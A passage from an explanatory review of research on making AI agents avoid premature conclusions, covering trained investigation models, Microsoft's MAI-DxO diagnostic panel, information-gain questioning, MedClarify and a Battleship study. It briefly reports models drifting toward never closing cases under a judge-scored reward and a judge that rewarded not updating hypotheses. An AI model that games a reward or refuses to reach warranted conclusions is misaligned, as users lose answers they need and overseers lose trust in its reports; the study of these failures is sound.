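Training on the examples made the model much more careful. The share of its causal claims that cited supporting evidence it had read rose from 26% to 78%. Answers that named the right cause without overstating the evidence rose from 3% to 43%. The model found the cause only slightly more often than before (56% of cases, up from 54%), so almost all of this gain came from overstating the evidence less. Overstatement also fell from 81% to 11% according to Claude Sonnet 5, the more lenient judge.

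But the model now closed fewer than half of the cases it should have closed. It had learned to do the equivalent of calling the engineer too often in the earlier outage example.

When trained without examples of undetermined cases, the model never left such a case open. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that the choice of training examples can produce premature closure, because the researchers removed one kind of example and saw the behavior change. It also fits the suggestion that Tülu 3 had seen too few questions with missing details. That model also had fewer training examples overall, but this can't be the main reason for the change, since a model trained on only a tenth of the full set still left 84.6% of undetermined cases open.

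Without the ledger, the model made slightly more correct decisions, though the difference could be due to chance. But removing the grounds for a conclusion changed those decisions much less. This drop in reliance on evidence is uncertain on the 23 accident and vehicle cases and clearer on a set of 62 that includes server faults. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have dropped the ledger as useless. Asking the untrained model to keep a ledger helped little, and the model still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers.

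#### What the rewards changed

Rewarding correct decisions about whether to close a case gave the largest gain in accuracy. The model earned 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 point otherwise, with small deductions for faults such as citing evidence it had not read. Balanced accuracy rose from 69.2 to 83.3. Within each source of cases, it rose from 60.4 to 74.1, so the model hadn't merely learned which agencies tend to solve their cases.

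The model also became less dependent on the evidence. On the 20 cases where the researchers found no sign that the removed facts survived elsewhere in the file, evidence dependence shrank from −23.3 to −5.0 points. The model discussed alternative explanations in 17% of its answers, down from 38%. The reward depended only on whether the model made the right decision, so it gave no credit for keeping the habits that the examples had taught.

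Investigations also became shorter, falling from an average of 5.5 turns to 4.6. The reward deducted 0.1 points for each turn after the sixth. A right decision earned 2 points more than a wrong one, so a seventh turn was worth taking if it raised the chance of a right decision by more than about 5 percentage points. The penalty was therefore small, and most investigations were already short enough to avoid it. The researchers didn't train a version without the penalty, so its effect on how early the model stopped is unknown.

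The accuracy figures come from only 64 cases, and the researchers used 22 of them to choose which version of the rewarded model to keep. The model did no worse on the other 42, but knowing the source alone is enough to answer 98% of those correctly, so that result offers little reassurance.

Bi and colleagues had first tried to reward good reasoning as well as good decisions, using another language model to score the quality of each answer. When this score counted on every run, the model drifted towards never closing a case. The researchers suggest that when all of the sampled answers to a case were wrong, the score still ranked some above others, which taught the model to be reluctant to close cases. This model had the lowest rate of overstating the evidence, at 19% of its answers, so it would have looked best on that measure alone.

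Counting the score only when the decision was right prevented the collapse, but balanced accuracy rose by just 3.8 points. An even earlier design had also rewarded the model for updating its hypotheses well. The researchers abandoned it because the judge gave higher marks for not updating at all.

Training to abstain on single questions didn't carry over to investigations. Abstain-R1, a small model trained this way, scored 27.9 for balanced accuracy, compared with 39.2 for the model it was built from. In 44% of its investigations, it never stated whether the case was closed, which may reflect its difficulty with long tasks as much as its caution.

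Even the best-trained models were poor at identifying what evidence was missing. After training on the examples, the model named a specific piece of missing evidence in only 32% of the answers that left a case open. It scored 0.38 out of 1 for describing the gap, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's 0.96. Rewarding the right decision left this score almost unchanged, at 0.39. A human investigator reading one of these answers would know that the case was unresolved, but often not which record to look for next.

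## Procedures that make agents compare hypotheses and ask

Developers can also change what an agent does without retraining it. The simplest way is to add an instruction, such as the safety prompts that made medical chatbots more cautious. The procedures in this section go further and make an agent list competing explanations, then look for evidence that would distinguish between them. Many resemble methods doctors have tried for avoiding premature closure. Doctors may not use a procedure they have learned, as happened with the residents who studied deliberate reflection, but a program can take an agent through every step each time.

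### A panel with a challenger

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test called SDBench. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or model being tested can then ask questions, order tests, or end the case by giving a diagnosis. Another language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because in early trials the reply "Not Available" gave away that the request was off track.

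Every test has a price, mostly taken from a large US health system's price list, and each visit for questions and examination costs $300, so a model that orders everything will look expensive even if it gets the diagnosis right. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if both would lead to largely the same care for the patient.

The researchers, who work at Microsoft, also built a procedure called MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five doctors:

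- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that best separate them.
- **Dr. Challenger** points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis.
- **Dr. Stewardship** suggests cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
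- **Dr. Checklist** makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests, or gives a diagnosis if it is certain enough.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
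| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels using o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One panel without a budget cut costs by 40% for o3, the best single model in the study, but raised its accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The panel's main benefit for o3 was therefore avoiding unnecessary tests. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across all models was 11 points. Nori and colleagues think that weaker models working alone considered too few diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have identified the correct one.

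In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital from the start, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

Dr. Challenger's role resembles the diagnostic cross-check between colleagues. However, a human colleague may know about a disease that the doctor has never considered, whereas all five members of this panel have the same knowledge. The panel does gather new evidence, because its discussions lead to questions and tests. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from having a challenger, because the five versions of MAI-DxO that the researchers compared differed in their budgets, the evidence they could request and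 the number of panels, but not in which doctors took part.

### The comparison with physicians

MAI-DxO was about four times as accurate as the physicians, but the comparison favored it in several ways. Seventeen of the physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and both groups would normally refer such cases to specialists. They also could not use search engines or other online sources, partly because the cases are published online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that such artificial conditions remove much of the complexity of real practice.

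A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly addresses this objection. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, while physicians diagnosed 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% correctly and physicians 47%. Much of that lead in emergency cases may come from the underlying model, because performance depends heavily on the model and the procedure's gains were limited in those cases, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

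The original SDBench also includes no patients who are healthy or have only a minor illness, so it can't measure how often MAI-DxO would misdiagnose a cold as a rare disease. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft plans to test the system at a Boston hospital.

Comparing the same model with and without the panel is more useful for studying premature closure than comparing it with doctors, because a model can beat a family doctor on rare diseases just by knowing more about them.

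### Choosing the most informative question

MAI-DxO relies on the model's judgment of which test will be most useful. Other procedures calculate the expected information gain of each question. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this in five steps:

1. The model lists hypotheses and discards any that conflict with the replies so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely each reply would be if each hypothesis were true.
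4. A program calculates the expected information gain and asks the question with the highest value.
5. The program records the reply, and the cycle starts again.

The program uses a rearranged version of the earlier formula, in which *H* is again entropy:

expected information gain = *H*(reply) − the average over hypotheses of *H*(reply if that hypothesis is true)

In the paper's example, the model is trying to identify a famous man born in the 20th century. The reply to "Is this person European?" is hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing who the man is would lower that to 0.17 bits, so the question provides 0.80 bits of information about his identity. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is also hard to predict (0.89 bits), but knowing who he is would lower the entropy only to 0.88 bits, so asking provides just 0.01 bits. A method that scored questions only by how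 unpredictable their replies are would rate the two about equally.

Choudhury and colleagues tested this procedure on 20 Questions with six models, all now old, while another language model answered the questions. On average, the procedure raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask an informative question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, including versions of the procedure without some of its steps.

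| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply asked an informative question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoned in writing before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Judged for itself which proposed question was best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Calculated the gain from an unchecked list of hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full procedure | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Without the check against earlier replies, the calculation did worse than simple prompting in two of the three categories. GPT-4o often listed hypotheses that earlier replies had ruled out, and it became too confident in a few of them. Calculating a question's value carefully doesn't help if the question only distinguishes between hypotheses that have been ruled out.

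The procedure resembles a doctor's written differential diagnosis, with an added step in which the agent works out what each possible reply would mean. This step gathers no evidence itself, but it helps the agent choose what new evidence to seek. The experiment tested how well the models chose questions, but it was a weak test of whether they stopped at the right time, because a wrong guess only used up one of the 20 questions.

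#### Follow-up questions in medicine

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to diagnosis. Its agent lists five possible diseases and writes questions that could refute the likeliest one and support one of the others. It also writes a question meant to uncover a disease that isn't on the list. For each question, the model works out how a "yes" or a "no" would change the probabilities of the diagnoses. The agent asks the question with the best score, updates its probabilities and repeats the process until one diagnosis is far enough ahead or it has asked ten questions.

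In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest. An agent that used ordinary follow-up questions kept asking about his heart and lungs, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

The researchers tested the small open model Llama 3.3-70B on 469 cases. When the model was given only the patient's basic details and main symptom, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than answering immediately, but only 5.7 points more accurate than asking ordinary follow-up questions. Most of the gain therefore came from asking any follow-up questions, and the rest reflects both the choice of questions and the method of updating probabilities.

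Choosing the right question mattered more when only one kind of information was missing. In cases where the researchers hid only the imaging results, ordinary questions improved accuracy by about one point, while MedClarify improved it by 23.7 points. When nearly everything is missing, most sensible questions will turn up something useful, but an agent that lacks only the scan has to ask about the scan. The simulated patient had the full case file, however, and could report findings that a real patient might not know. It also replied clearly, which Wong and colleagues say may make the results look better than they would be in a clinic.

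MedClarify's calculation is flawed because it gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, however likely each reply is. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and a symptom occurs in 4% of patients with one of them and never in the other. Nearly every patient will say "no", which barely changes the probabilities of the two diseases, so the question yields only about 0.02 bits of information on average. With equal weights, it appears to yield 0.5 bits. MedClarify's score has two other components that may reduce the harm, but an agent could still waste questions on rare symptoms.

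### Collaborative Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied how well agents ask questions and how well they use the replies. They created a cooperative two-player version of Battleship. The Captain has to find four ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. On each turn, the Captain can fire at a square or ask a question, with a limit of 40 shots and 15 questions. The Spotter sees the whole board but can only answer "yes" or "no".

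Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, with a Captain who asked questions and a Spotter who answered them. Captains asked an average of 8.2 questions per game, and pairs who asked more tended to score higher. Human Spotters answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Across 15 language models, having the model reason in writing and then write a short program to compute the answer raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points.

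The researchers then gave the Captain three kinds of help. All of them use a program that generates many possible boards and gives more weight to those that fit the replies so far.

- **Better questions:** the language model proposes several questions, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
- **Better shots:** the program fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.
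- **Better timing:** the program asks a question only if the reply should improve the next shot by enough to justify waiting.

The help with questions raised the average information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question. The maximum possible gain was about 0.53 bits per question, because the program assumed 10% of the replies would be wrong. Llama 4 Scout, a weak model, had spent 18.5% of its questions on things it could already have worked out, and this fell to 0.2% with the help.

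The table shows the Captain's score, from 0 to 1, which rewards finding the ships without wasting shots.

| | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| With better questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| With better shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| With better questions and shots | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| With all three | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

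With all three kinds of help, Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. It also beat GPT-5 working alone in 67% of games, at about 1% of the cost. (The researchers calculated these rates by comparing separate games on the same boards.)

Most of the improvement came from better shots, which alone added 0.318 to Llama 4 Scout's score, while better questions alone added 0.026. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the most likely square scored 0.614, almost the same as people (0.615). Llama 4 Scout had been asking questions and then firing as if it had learned little from them, much like the outage agent that rolled back regardless of what its check found. Once the program chose its shots, better questions added 0.056, about twice as much as they added alone. GPT-5 gained little from any of the help, probably because it already did something similar.

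The clinical remedies include no close equivalent of the help with shots, although a doctor who calculates a probability with Bayes' rule does something similar. The help adds no evidence, so its success shows that further analysis of existing evidence can help a great deal when a reliable program does the calculation. But the rules of Battleship let that program generate any possible board, whereas no program can generate every possible cause of an outage with the right probabilities. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that other uses may require a model of the world that the agent has to learn.

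### Looking for evidence against the leading explanation

In *evidence-first investigation*, an agent looks for observations that would count against its current explanation instead of calculating information gain. Marozzo and Liò (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* on faults in machinery, electrical equipment and plumbing. One example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start but runs normally once it is going.

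One part of the agent interviews the user and proposes a cause, such as a faulty pressure switch in a pump that fails to start. A second part keeps a separate list of possible causes and might favor a worn-out starting capacitor. A third part looks for an observation that would distinguish between the two causes. It might ask whether the motor hums or is silent when the pump fails to start. A hum would suggest that power is reaching the motor, which makes a faulty switch less likely.

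The agent may continue while a rival cause remains unchallenged, even if the first two parts agree. At the end, the interviewer's diagnosis stands unless the agent cites something the user reported that favors another cause and a separate check confirms it. A user's own theory about the fault does not count as evidence.

The researchers compared several procedures on 100 solved problems from technical forums, using Gemini 3.8 Flash. A score of 100 means the agent found the right component and the right fault, and lower scores give partial credit.

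| Procedure | Average score | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 67.3 | 0 |
| Compares explanations without asking | 67.5 | 0 |
| Compares explanations and asks | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| Asks up to five questions | 72.3 | 5.0 |
| Explores and prunes many lines of reasoning | 61.5 | 2.5 |
| Evidence-first investigation | 79.2 | 5.2 |

Comparing explanations made almost no difference until the agent could also ask questions. Doctors who only slowed down were similarly no more accurate. The questions also have to be useful. Evidence-first investigation scored about seven points higher than the procedure limited to five questions, although both asked about the same number of questions. That difference is somewhat uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap and Gemini also played the user and graded the answers.

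This procedure is the closest to deliberate reflection. Unlike the people who tried that exercise, the agent can ask the user for a missing finding. But it can learn only what the user has already noticed, because the researchers did not let it request new physical tests.

Marozzo and Liò also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. The score fell from 79.2 to 74.0 without the search for contrary observations, and to 72.8 without the separate list of causes and the steps that depend on it.

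#### When the right cause is missing from the list

When the agent could not add new causes during the investigation, its score fell to 76.5. The quality of its list fell more. If someone who knew the answer had picked the best cause on each list, the score would have been 89.2 with the full procedure and 79.3 when the agent could not add causes. The first list often lacked a good explanation, and the user's replies helped the agent think of one. Procedures that fix their hypotheses at the start cannot add a missing explanation later.

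Even with the full procedure, the agent's answers scored ten points lower than the best causes on its lists would have. The procedure that explored many lines of reasoning considered 21 causes per problem, more than any other, but its answers scored 22.5 points lower than the best causes it considered. Lambe's medical students had the same difficulty when they wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another. Longer lists are useful only if the agent can tell which entry is right, and sometimes the user doesn't have the information needed to decide.

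The agent resisted misleading suggestions fairly well. When the researchers added a plausible but wrong theory from the user to ten problems, the average score fell from 80 to 76, and the agent adopted the wrong theory in two. Ten problems are too few to estimate how often it would do so in practice.

### Written records of what is known and missing

An agent may also find the fact it needs and later fail to use it. Kausik and colleagues describe a search agent that had to name the mother of the screenwriter of the film *WarGames*. In its second round of searching, it found a passage naming her as Jane Greer. Several rounds later, it reasoned about the screenwriters without mentioning their mothers, and it answered incorrectly.

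The researchers gave search agents a short written record of confirmed facts and open questions. After each search, a separate call to the language model updates the record, which replaces the accumulated search results in the agent's prompt. They tested this with four existing search procedures on three sets of questions. Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve combinations, by up to about 11 percentage points, and fell slightly in the other two.

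A record in ordinary prose usually worked better than one with fixed fields. The fixed format encouraged the model to write "no evidence" beside open questions, which could make an answerable question look like a dead end. All these results come from one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and stronger models may lose track of fewer facts.

A record preserves what the agent has found and reminds it what to look for next, though it adds no new evidence. In medicine, the nearest equivalent is the digital time-out in which residents were asked to summarize the problem and state their uncertainty. The Nautil experiments used a similar record, a hypothesis ledger, but it helped little when the researchers merely asked an untrained model to keep one. Here, a program updates the record after every search, so the agent can't neglect it.

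A written record can also preserve a mistake. In the vasculitis case, a provisional diagnosis gradually became a definite one in the patient's chart. The same could happen to an agent if the model records a guess as a fact, because the original search results are no longer in the agent's instructions. Kausik and colleagues warn that small errors in early rounds can become assumptions in later ones.

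They also tested different ways to decide when an agent should stop searching. A simple program ended the search when the agent kept repeating similar queries and finding nothing new. In one test on questions about computer code, this reduced the amount of text processed by 39% and improved accuracy. Having the language model judge whether the search had stalled worked less well. With neutral instructions it stopped too early, and with cautious ones it searched so long that it processed more than twice as much text as with no check. The program detects only that a search has become repetitive, not whether the agent has enough evidence, so it wouldn't catch an agent that confidently stops after one search.

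### When more questions do harm

Telling a model that it may ask questions can make it less accurate, as it did in the original MediQ experiments. In Battleship, weak models gained little from better questions until a program helped them use the replies. It makes sense to test whether an agent can use a fact it is given before encouraging it to ask for more.

Asking also takes people's time. Marozzo and Liò had ten technically trained people try four of the procedures on their own problems. The participants rated evidence-first investigation 3.0 out of 5 for time efficiency, compared with 4.8 for a direct answer. They still preferred the investigation overall, by 4.5 to 3.0, and several said the questions increased their trust in the answer. Trust is a risky measure of success here, because a thorough interview may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

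Simulating replies also takes computing time. When GPT-5 proposed several questions per turn in Battleship, the cost of 54 games rose from $144 to $368, and its score fell slightly. The extra procedure may not help a capable model on a familiar kind of problem. But Nori and colleagues paid only about 15 cents per case for MAI-DxO's computing, far less than the price of a brain scan, so even a modest improvement in the choice of tests would save more than the computing cost.
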